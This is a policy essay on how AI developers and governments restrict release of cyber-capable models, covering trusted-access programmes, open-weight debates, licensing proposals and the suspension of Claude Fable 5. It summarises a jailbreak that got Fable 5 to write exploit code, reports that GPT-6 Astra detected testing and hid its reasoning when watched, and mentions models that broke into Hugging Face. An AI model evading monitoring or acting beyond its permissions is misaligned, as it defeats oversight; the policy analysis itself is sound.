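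Vetting users doesn't address OpenAI's other concern about Astra, that the model might take unauthorised actions by itself. Trusted users may therefore need fewer filters on their requests but just as much monitoring of what the model does.

### Google's phased release

Google published more detailed rules for its users. In July, it had already limited a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to selected partners (TechRepublic, *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*, 2026). In September, it launched the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders early access to its most advanced cyber models. According to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and companies whose technology many others depend on.

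Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes how organisations gain access to the cyber model. They apply through Google's cloud sales teams, and Google checks their security history and record of ethical conduct. Accepted organisations may use the model for defensive work and academic research, including authorised attack simulations and malware analysis, but must limit access to their own security teams. They must also track each employee's use and adopt phishing-resistant login methods, and they may not share or resell access.

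On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and released it first to Fairwind's defenders, a select group, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google's chief AI architect said that releasing abilities at this level safely "requires a phased approach", according to AFP. The company also volunteered early access to the US government and said it would gather feedback from testers before a wide release.

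About two weeks after the announcement, Google extended access to Argon to developers and businesses through its paid API and to subscribers on its Pro and Ultra plans, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Users of the free service still had to wait. Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google had used the interval to test its safeguards further and would continue to reserve a version with looser cyber restrictions for vetted specialists in Fairwind.

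Fairwind's defenders got two advantages, a two-week head start on the general model and continuing use of a less restricted one. The second may well matter more, because a big company can spend two weeks just getting permission to install new software, and the head start ends when everyone else gets the model.

Google released its later models in different ways. In late October it again gave vetted defenders first access to a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). But it released Gemini 4 Neon straight to developers and paying subscribers, and promised Fairwind members a cyber version within days (Financial Express, *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched*). On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, Google reported 88.2% for Carbon and 90.5% for Neon, though the second score may belong to Neon's cyber version.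 Skill at finding flaws therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference. Google may have been more confident in Neon's safeguards, or less willing to delay its sales.

### Who gets left out

One objection to these programmes is that they favour large American companies, such as the five Glasswing partners named above. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved in both Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber. Companies with the most money and the best security staff get the strongest tools, while a small hospital, which may not have the staff to run either version, gets the guarded one.

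Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt accept the usual point that the programmes bring broad benefits, including to the hospital, because those giants make its software and can repair a flaw once for all their customers. But a repair protects only those who install it, and hospitals and utilities often can't shut down their systems to do so. If AI finds flaws faster than these organisations can deal with them, attackers may have more openings. The strongest models are also expensive. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos cost about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Their estimate appears to predate Mythos 5, which costs less than half as much as Mythos Preview, but even half that gap is large for a water company.

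Google has a better answer to the complaint about nationality. Flynn says Fairwind had more than 650 partners worldwide at its launch, and *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes a satisfied user at Thales, a French company. Google says its specialised cyber model costs a fraction of what the largest models do. It also lets any cloud customer use CodeMender, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, with publicly available models. Its charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 clinics that offer free security help to American hospitals, school districts and utilities. The clinics may help a small hospital more than a place in Fairwind would, since they provide people as well as software.

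Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to fill the remaining gaps by negotiating access for federal agencies, their contractors and infrastructure operators, and by supporting the development of AI systems that suggest other protections when an operator can't install a fix. This would help American hospitals, but a hospital in Kenya would still depend on a foreign company or government deciding that it was important enough to help.

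### Bad vetting and stolen accounts

Attackers also have a reason to steal a model with its safeguards lifted. They can target the developer, a contractor that helps run the programme, or any organisation with access. Taking over an employee's account may let them use the model without stealing it.

Admitting more organisations is fairer, but it makes this problem worse. Suppose that each partner has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, independently of the others. With 12 partners, the chance of at least one break-in in a given year is about 11%. With 650, it is over 99%. The 1% is invented, and Google gives its restricted models to only some of its 650 partners, but the risk still rises as more partners get access.

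Supporters can reply that a stolen account is much less serious than a stolen model. Because the developer hosts the model, it can watch for unusual use and close the account, so the number of break-ins matters less than how quickly someone notices each one. Google's login rules make theft harder, and its ban on sharing means that a login from outside the security team is a warning sign. Anthropic's 30-day records help it reconstruct what an intruder did.

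That works well against attacks that take weeks, but less well if an intruder can get a working exploit in an afternoon, because closing the account won't take the exploit back. A dishonest employee with trusted access poses the same problem and would also pass the login checks. In the earlier arithmetic, a leak of one account in a thousand could release far more than a thousandth of the harm. Vetted users may therefore still need limits on what they can do with a model. Google added some to CodeMender in November. Help Net Security reports that businesses could run simulated attacks inside an isolated machine, and that the tool had new human checks before it could write files or run commands. These checks mainly guard against mistakes by the model, but isolation also makes it harder to turn a test attack into a real one.

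### Claims outsiders can't check

When only a few organisations can use a model, everyone else must largely take the developer's word for what it can do. Google said that early testers used Argon to find a flaw in hospital software that other advanced models had missed. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world for cybersecurity. Such claims help to justify the restrictions and make good advertising. The partners who could check these claims are customers who may want to keep their access, and independent researchers can't repeat the tests.

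Developers do allow some outside testing. Anthropic had external testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, attack Fable 5's classifiers before launch. It also released the same underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so anyone can learn a lot about Mythos 5 by examining Fable 5. Google's phased release of Gemini 4 Argon allowed wider comparisons within weeks. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that Argon had matched GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

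None of this lets the public test the part that is still restricted. A general score reveals little about what Argon can do with looser cyber safeguards, and someone who asks Fable 5 for an exploit gets an answer from Opus 4.8. Publishing the details of a flaw after it is fixed would help researchers judge how hard it was to find, but they still couldn't tell how many attempts the model needed or how much people helped.

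### The vendor as gatekeeper

A developer that vets users also decides which companies get a valuable product first. If two security firms compete for the same clients, the one with early access can find more flaws and advertise that it did. A developer may also favour its big customers or keep out its competitors. Google, for example, runs Fairwind but also sells its own security services, so it may have to vet its competitors. Organisations apply to Fairwind through Google's cloud sales teams, so the programme may also help Google sell cloud services.

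The simplest defence of letting the developer choose who gets access is that someone has to, and the developer knows the most about its model. It also has a commercial reason to choose careful users, because a disaster caused by a user would damage its reputation. Glasswing offers some evidence that developers won't shut out their rivals, since Anthropic included Google, a direct competitor in AI. But Google's software is so widespread that leaving it out would have been hard to justify. How a developer treats a small security start-up, which has no such bargaining power, would be a better test of whether it chooses fairly.

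An applicant who is refused can cite published criteria, such as Google's, although Google still decides whether the applicant meets them. An independent body could vet applicants instead, particularly those that compete with the developer. It could check credentials once for several developers, which would spare small firms from applying to each. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the US government should have a larger role because it has secret intelligence about threats and knows which systems its agencies depend on. But the government would bring its own preferences, and a security researcher in a country it distrusts might have a better chance of approval from a company that wants customers.

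## The case for releasing without such conditions

Threshold policies and trusted access programmes withhold a capability from some people, at least for a while. Critics argue that most of the people shut out are harmless, and that everyone is safer when the tool is widely available than when a few companies decide who gets it. Most of these critics are defending open-weight models.

### Who rejects what

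The dispute intensified in July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said performed about as well as the leading American ones. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to Microsoft's copy.

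The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace. They favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" but oppose restricting open weights as a category. OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their own leading models hosted and under threshold policies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote when he shared the letter that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post Takes On Washington's Chinese AI*.

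Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objects to outside rules that delay the public's access, but Meta has a release condition of its own. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August, he said that the company's independent directors would approve safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. He didn't say what the criteria were. The same day, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop, and said it would do the same with its best model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*.

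The investor David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, rejects government conditions more broadly. He said AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves and that the warnings were "becoming a panic", CBS News reports. Trump has called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". In August his administration told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). In November a White House official again described its policy as "strong support" for such models, though the government was also considering tougher action against Chinese ones (The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*).

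Hardly anyone who has argued the case in detail thinks a developer should release a model whatever the tests show. Critics disagree with supporters about who may impose conditions, whether conditions may apply to model weights, and how much evidence of harm should be required first.

### Measuring risk against what people already have

A chatbot can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but people can also find such information on the internet. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that open models should be assessed by their *marginal risk*, the danger they add to that from closed models and older technology. (The 25 authors included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open models.) The paper cites two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve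 people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

They propose six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
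6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. None of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk to society, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

The method can also count against openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. But they found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but someone can adapt an open image model to a particular victim and share the adapted model with others, who need no skill to use it.

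OpenAI applied similar reasoning to its open-weight model, gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company put more emphasis than in earlier releases on what the model added to existing technology, because it could do little to intervene after publishing the weights. It compared gpt-oss with closed models and three Chinese open-weight models.

The case for open weights gets stronger as the safeguards on hosted models get weaker, because publishing the weights then adds less harm. In the invented units used earlier, unguarded release does 150 units of harm. If people can already use a hosted version whose safeguards let a fifth of that through, publishing the weights adds 120 units. If the hosted safeguards let nine-tenths through, it adds only 15. Kapoor and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that closed models are safer, and note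 that the safeguards on those models can fail.

Supporters of conditions worry that many small increases in harm can add up to a large one. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, each adding 5 units of harm beyond what was already available. A rule that allows each release to add up to 10 units would permit all ten, for a total of 50. Anthropic excluded other companies' models from its baseline in 2023 for this reason. A developer can fairly reply that holding back its own model would have prevented only 5 of the 50 units, so a rule for the whole industry might prevent more harm than restraint by a single company.

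The argument from marginal risk does not support releasing a capability that no available model has, because nearly all of the risk would be marginal. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly reserves its most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed ones. It also warns that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow, because people can keep modifying the model.

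Kapoor and colleagues accept some of these limits. They say their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks, and that it misses dangers nobody has thought of. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the extra risk from open models as unclear. Because of that uncertainty, critics of restriction want to wait for evidence before imposing rules, while their opponents want models tested before release.

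### More people finding flaws and building defences

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, runs much of the internet, and the signatories of Nvidia's letter think open models can become secure in the same way. Outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses, develop safeguards and use it to protect other systems. In an interview quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Free AI is great’*, Huang said that relying on one model would create "one single point of attack".

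Access to weights helps researchers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some studies of how models work internally are impossible without it. One team wanted to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic posts, but a typical hosted model's filters would have removed those posts. When a company retires a hosted model, nobody can repeat an experiment that used it.

The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. When maintainers fix a security hole in an open-source program, the people at risk can protect themselves by installing the fix. If someone finds a way to make an open model help with weapons, the developer can publish a better version, but the attacker can keep the old one. Openness also hasn't yet produced dependable protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature.

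The claim about protecting other systems has better evidence. The Straits Times reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. A trusted access programme might have met the same need, but only if Hugging Face had already joined one, whereas it could use the open model during the attack without asking anyone's permission.

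Defenders also have better access to their own systems than an intruder does, and can use AI to watch for signs of attack. Kapoor and colleagues also cite work in which a language model extended the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a tool that finds flaws by feeding programs unexpected inputs. But their finding of low marginal risk depends on the assumptions that defenders will invest in such tools, that better models won't dramatically shift the balance towards attackers, and that defenders will keep better access than attackers to the best tools. Releasing the strongest model to everyone at once would undermine the last assumption, because attackers would get it on the same day as defenders. The finding also dates from early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws, so it is weak evidence about the risk from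 a model like Astra.

Amodei replied to the letter in a July statement on Anthropic's website. He agreed that open models widen access and increase competition, and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. But he thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. He gave the example of biology, where he fears a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a worry that testing should settle, and cites no measurements to support it. Still, the example shows why the record of open-source software can't simply be applied to biology, since a defence against a virus can't be distributed to everyone the way a software update can.

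### The danger of a few gatekeepers

Zuckerberg's main argument is about power. In the Meta essay he asks readers to imagine that only one person has a *superintelligence*, an AI with abilities beyond any human's, that specialises in cybersecurity. That person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, Zuckerberg says, people would use them to secure every system. He argues the same about lawyers. If only one side had a superintelligent lawyer, it would win cases it deserved to lose, but if both sides had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He concludes that the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

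Kapoor and colleagues make a more modest version of the argument. The developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable for all its users, much as a social media platform does. With an open model, other people can set different limits. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models would do much to reduce concentration further up the supply chain, in chips and computing power.

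Unlike the argument from marginal risk, the argument from concentrated power gets stronger when a capability is new. If only one company can break into most computers, it has far more power over everyone else than it would if its rivals could do the same. Conditional release doesn't remove that power. Under Glasswing, Anthropic still had the model and chose who else could use it.

But a balance of power protects people only where one person's capability counteracts another's. Lawyers argue against each other, so the effects of giving both sides better lawyers can cancel out. A second person who can make a dangerous virus does nothing to protect anyone from the first. In cybersecurity, the balance depends on whether people fix their systems before someone attacks them, and many small organisations can't.

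Access for everyone doesn't require open weights either. Meta itself plans free AI agents for billions of people, which it could offer as a hosted service with safeguards. It also promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what a user does. That would protect people from surveillance by the company or a government, but it would prevent Meta from keeping the kind of records Anthropic uses to detect misuse.

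Amodei also fears concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian governments. In his statement for Anthropic, he says the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security ministry. Publishing the weights of other models wouldn't prevent that, and he would rather limit China's access to advanced chips, a policy Zuckerberg also supports. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rejects the choice between a few superintelligences and billions of them. He told Fortune (2026) that governments should help pause advanced AI development and favour "controllable AI tools" instead.

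Companies on both sides of this debate have commercial interests. Anthropic earns money from closed models. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in an interview quoted by The Indian Express that "Free AI should be great for chips."

### Rules that bind only the careful

If one company waits for safeguards and a rival doesn't, attackers can use the rival's model, so the careful company loses sales without making the public much safer. Zuckerberg extends this argument to countries. He writes in the Meta essay that companies copy innovations within months, and that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk.

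The danger from attackers and the loss of a national lead need separate answers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model can delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers if the attackers find alternatives faster, though release may still be worse overall. As for the national lead, a company that delays a release loses customers and revenue, but it can still use the model internally and train the next one, so a month's delay in release needn't delay research by a month.

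Amodei's answer is to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He admits that this requirement would have to be global to be effective, and so would need China's agreement. He thinks China may agree because biological weapons threaten it too. Until the requirement is global, the objection still applies to models released outside the reach of the countries that require the tests.

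The objection has less force against a developer with a clear lead, since nobody else can yet release what it is holding back. Zuckerberg accepts this, writing that if American companies were more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks "may lead to safer solutions". What remains of Anthropic's promise to delay is close to this position. Meta and Anthropic therefore disagree less about the principle than their public quarrel suggests, though they could still disagree about how often any developer has such a lead and who should decide whether it does.

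Zuckerberg also proposes giving the US government copies of new models while they are still in training, along with engineers to help it fix critical systems. He accepts that the government might need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. This is a form of differential access, with the government as the first trusted user. He hopes to give the government a head start without making the public wait, but that works only if the critical systems are fixed by the time the model is finished.

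### Stopping harm further along

An attacker needs more than a model. Someone who wants to build a virus from a design also needs the DNA, for example, and a supplier that checks its customers and orders could stop the attack whichever AI the attacker used, if any. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack and that controls at later stages may work better. Zuckerberg similarly expects physical materials to be easier to control than knowledge, and he wants regulators to approve new treatments faster so that society can respond to an attack.

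Kapoor and colleagues show how this might work for sexual images made without consent. They think it is too late to stop people from having image models, because the models run on phones and laptops. Authorities and websites can still act against versions adapted to make such images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. This is only a partial remedy, because people can move to small or encrypted services.

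Supporters of conditional release often want these defences too. Hart reports in The Verge that in 2026 Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman signed a letter asking Congress for new rules on suppliers to close what they called a biosecurity gap. They don't think later controls make conditions on models unnecessary.

Such controls can replace safeguards on the model only if there is a stage of the attack that someone can control. Zuckerberg assumes that dangerous biological work requires materials that governments can restrict, but in Amodei's scenario widely available materials are enough. If Amodei is right, checks on suppliers would miss the attacks he fears most. Neither man's text includes the evidence needed to decide between them. A cyberattack needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, so the main defence outside the model is to repair the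 target, which can take months.

For a new capability, when a safeguard takes effect matters as much as where it is applied. A law that Congress hasn't passed can't stop an attacker who downloads a model today. A developer could wait until the suppliers' checks or software repairs were in place and then publish the weights without further restrictions, but that would still be a conditional release, with the safeguard outside the model.

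Zuckerberg would rather respond to evidence of harm. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble, and says that if harmful cases do appear, "we should adjust our strategy". But in those decades the work took skills few people had, and a capable model might remove that obstacle. Adjusting later would also be much easier for a hosted model than for published weights.

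## The case for taking the decision away from the developer

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about how to release powerful models, but both run companies that make most of their own release decisions. Some critics would let developers release dangerous capabilities with safeguards if someone else judged whether the safeguards were good enough. Others think companies should stop building the most dangerous systems, because declaring each new model safe enough to ship keeps the race going.

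### An outside judge

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, ARI, an American advocacy group, called the decision responsible but noted that little would compel the next developer to do the same. It cited an allegation that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company classed as High in cybersecurity, without safeguards that some people thought its own rules required. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to relying on the discretion of a few executives. She compares AI with medicine, where companies must run clinical trials under a regulator's rules.

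OpenAI's release of Astra in September gave these critics a stronger example. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests might not carry over to ordinary use. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez adds that since 2025 OpenAI's framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

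ARI wants developers to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The aviation and energy industries already use safety cases. The developer has to state its assumptions and remaining doubts, and independent evaluators check the argument before release. Much of the disagreement about outside judges is about who has the burden of proof. Under ARI's proposal, if the evaluators can't tell whether a model is safe, the developer has failed to make its case. Under OpenAI's own process, the company could weigh the same result against other evidence and go ahead with the release.

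The campaign group ControlAI would require developers to get a licence and submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable danger. Large data centres would also need a licence. So would companies that build applications on a licensed model, to stop them from modifying it in ways that break the safety rules.

An outside body has little power over releases if it can't block them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Under this proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline, even if they were late only because CAISI had too few staff.

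Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes a licensing body for AI like the one for medicines. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. He would rather have private organisations verify companies' safety claims. But both public agencies and private organisations may struggle to find good verifiers. Hatheway points out that most researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that make them.

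A check at release can also come too late. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, note that the models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing and had no outside users. They want policymakers to oversee research and testing as well. That is harder to enforce, because outsiders can see that a company has released a model but not how it runs an experiment.

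### The order of 2 June

The US government began making some release decisions in the spring, before it had a formal procedure. The White House refused to let Anthropic admit more companies to Project Glasswing, and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had the legal authority to block the expansion. He thought a formal approval system for the largest models might already be necessary. He considered informal decisions worse, because they favour well-connected companies and leave everyone else unable to plan.

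On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary procedure. According to TechCentral, developers can offer the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Ball predicted that the voluntary scheme would in practice work as a compulsory licence.

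### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had taken part in testing Fable 5 and had approved its release.

Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* quotes Anthropic's first statement, which described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Amazon's chief executive told US officials about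 the finding.

On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

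#### The government's reasons

The government never published a full explanation. Reuters, which saw Lutnick's letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Bloomberg also saw the letter but reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an enemy's military could use for intelligence (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, carried by The Straits Times). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had led to the order.

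These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Checks on users would address a fear of foreign spies, a better filter would address a jailbreak, and new procedures or closer supervision might address a company's recklessness. None of these accounts includes a test that Fable 5 had to pass to return.

#### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit. It said Amazon's prompts had unlocked only requests that were probably harmless, which its classifiers blocked as a margin for error.

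This is the marginal-risk argument again, this time supported by specific comparisons, although Anthropic ran them on its own product. Some outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter from cybersecurity leaders asking the government to reverse the order. In an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), he said Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws but not as far ahead of the others as people believed. He also thought Anthropic had partly caused its own trouble by presenting Mythos as spectacularly better than everything else.

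#### How the models came back

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. The government cleared Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, before the guarded version, which makes sense if its main concern was who could use the model.

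Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). But the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

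Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the old safeguards, even though weakness in those safeguards had prompted the suspension.

#### A condition without a standard

Both sides could have been right about the jailbreak. Fable 5's safeguards had failed to block something Anthropic meant them to block, but the failure gave attackers no new ability. The model therefore failed a rule that safeguards must work as designed but passed a rule that a release must not add much harm. Nobody had agreed on a rule, so Anthropic could not have known before the launch which result would get its model withdrawn.

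Anthropic had said at launch that no model was likely to be completely resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, recalling models over any jailbreak would keep every strong model off the market. Fable 5 would have stayed on sale if only a universal jailbreak justified a recall, since nobody had found one. The government's threshold was somewhere between the two. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

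There is a case for the government's order, because officials had a report from a credible source and couldn't yet know how far the problem went. If Amazon's prompts had turned out to be part of a universal jailbreak, less than three weeks offline would have been a small loss. Anthropic hosts its models, so it could withdraw them the same day and restore them later. These reasons support a short suspension during an investigation, with a stated test for ending it, but Lutnick's order applied "until further notice".

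The choice of law made matters worse because it left the department's authority in doubt. Reddie explains that export controls regulate goods, software and technical information that cross borders, whereas Fable 5 stayed on computers in the United States and people abroad sent it requests. Experts told Reuters that export rules do not cover this kind of remote access, and one of them said the department had never used this power before.

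### GPT-5.6 and the secret standard

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. On 26 June, it announced it would delay the full launch at the government's request and start with a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities. It called this temporary and said such a process shouldn't become permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

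Altman's distinction matters for differential access. A government that tests a model learns what it can do, but a government that chooses the customers can also unfairly favour some of them, as critics fear companies do in their own access programmes. A customer that one company turns away can try another, but it can't go to another government for approval.

Ball concluded that his prediction had come true. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he complains that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, including the administration. He expected officials to keep refusing general releases until they had a standard, and doubted that they could write a good one soon. They had fired a newly appointed head of CAISI within days, and its staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the period after Mythos appeared. Ball also stressed the cost of delay, since a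 developer earns back much of its training bill in the few months before competitors catch up. (He adds that the post does not represent the views of OpenAI.)

The White House later discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for testing cyber risks, but Semafor reports that it does not plan to publish the details. Safety advocates objected that governments don't use secret tests for medicines or cars. Semafor's columnist replied that there was not yet much to hide, because no one knows how to certify a model as safe. He thought the real purpose was to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private.

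Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the exact test questions would help a developer train its model to pass, and publishing a successful attack would help criminals. But officials could keep both secret and still publish what they test for, what counts as a failure and how a company can appeal.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

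### What the law requires before release

Laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to assess risks and disclose what they find. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator a veto. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. They don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall one, and can fine them if they don't comply. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

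Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require AI developers to publish safety frameworks and *system cards*, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Who judges the safeguards | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | The developer, with the Commission able to check | Yes, though developers need no prior approval |
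| EU Code of Practice | Report to the EU's AI Office on each model | The developer | None beyond the Act |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Publish a framework and a report on each new model | The developer | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | The developer | No |
| US executive order of 2 June | Offer early access, voluntarily | Government testers | Not formally |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls and an external audit | The developer and its auditor | No |
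| US export controls | Get a licence if the Commerce Department demands one | The Commerce Department | Yes, but of doubtful legality for hosted models |

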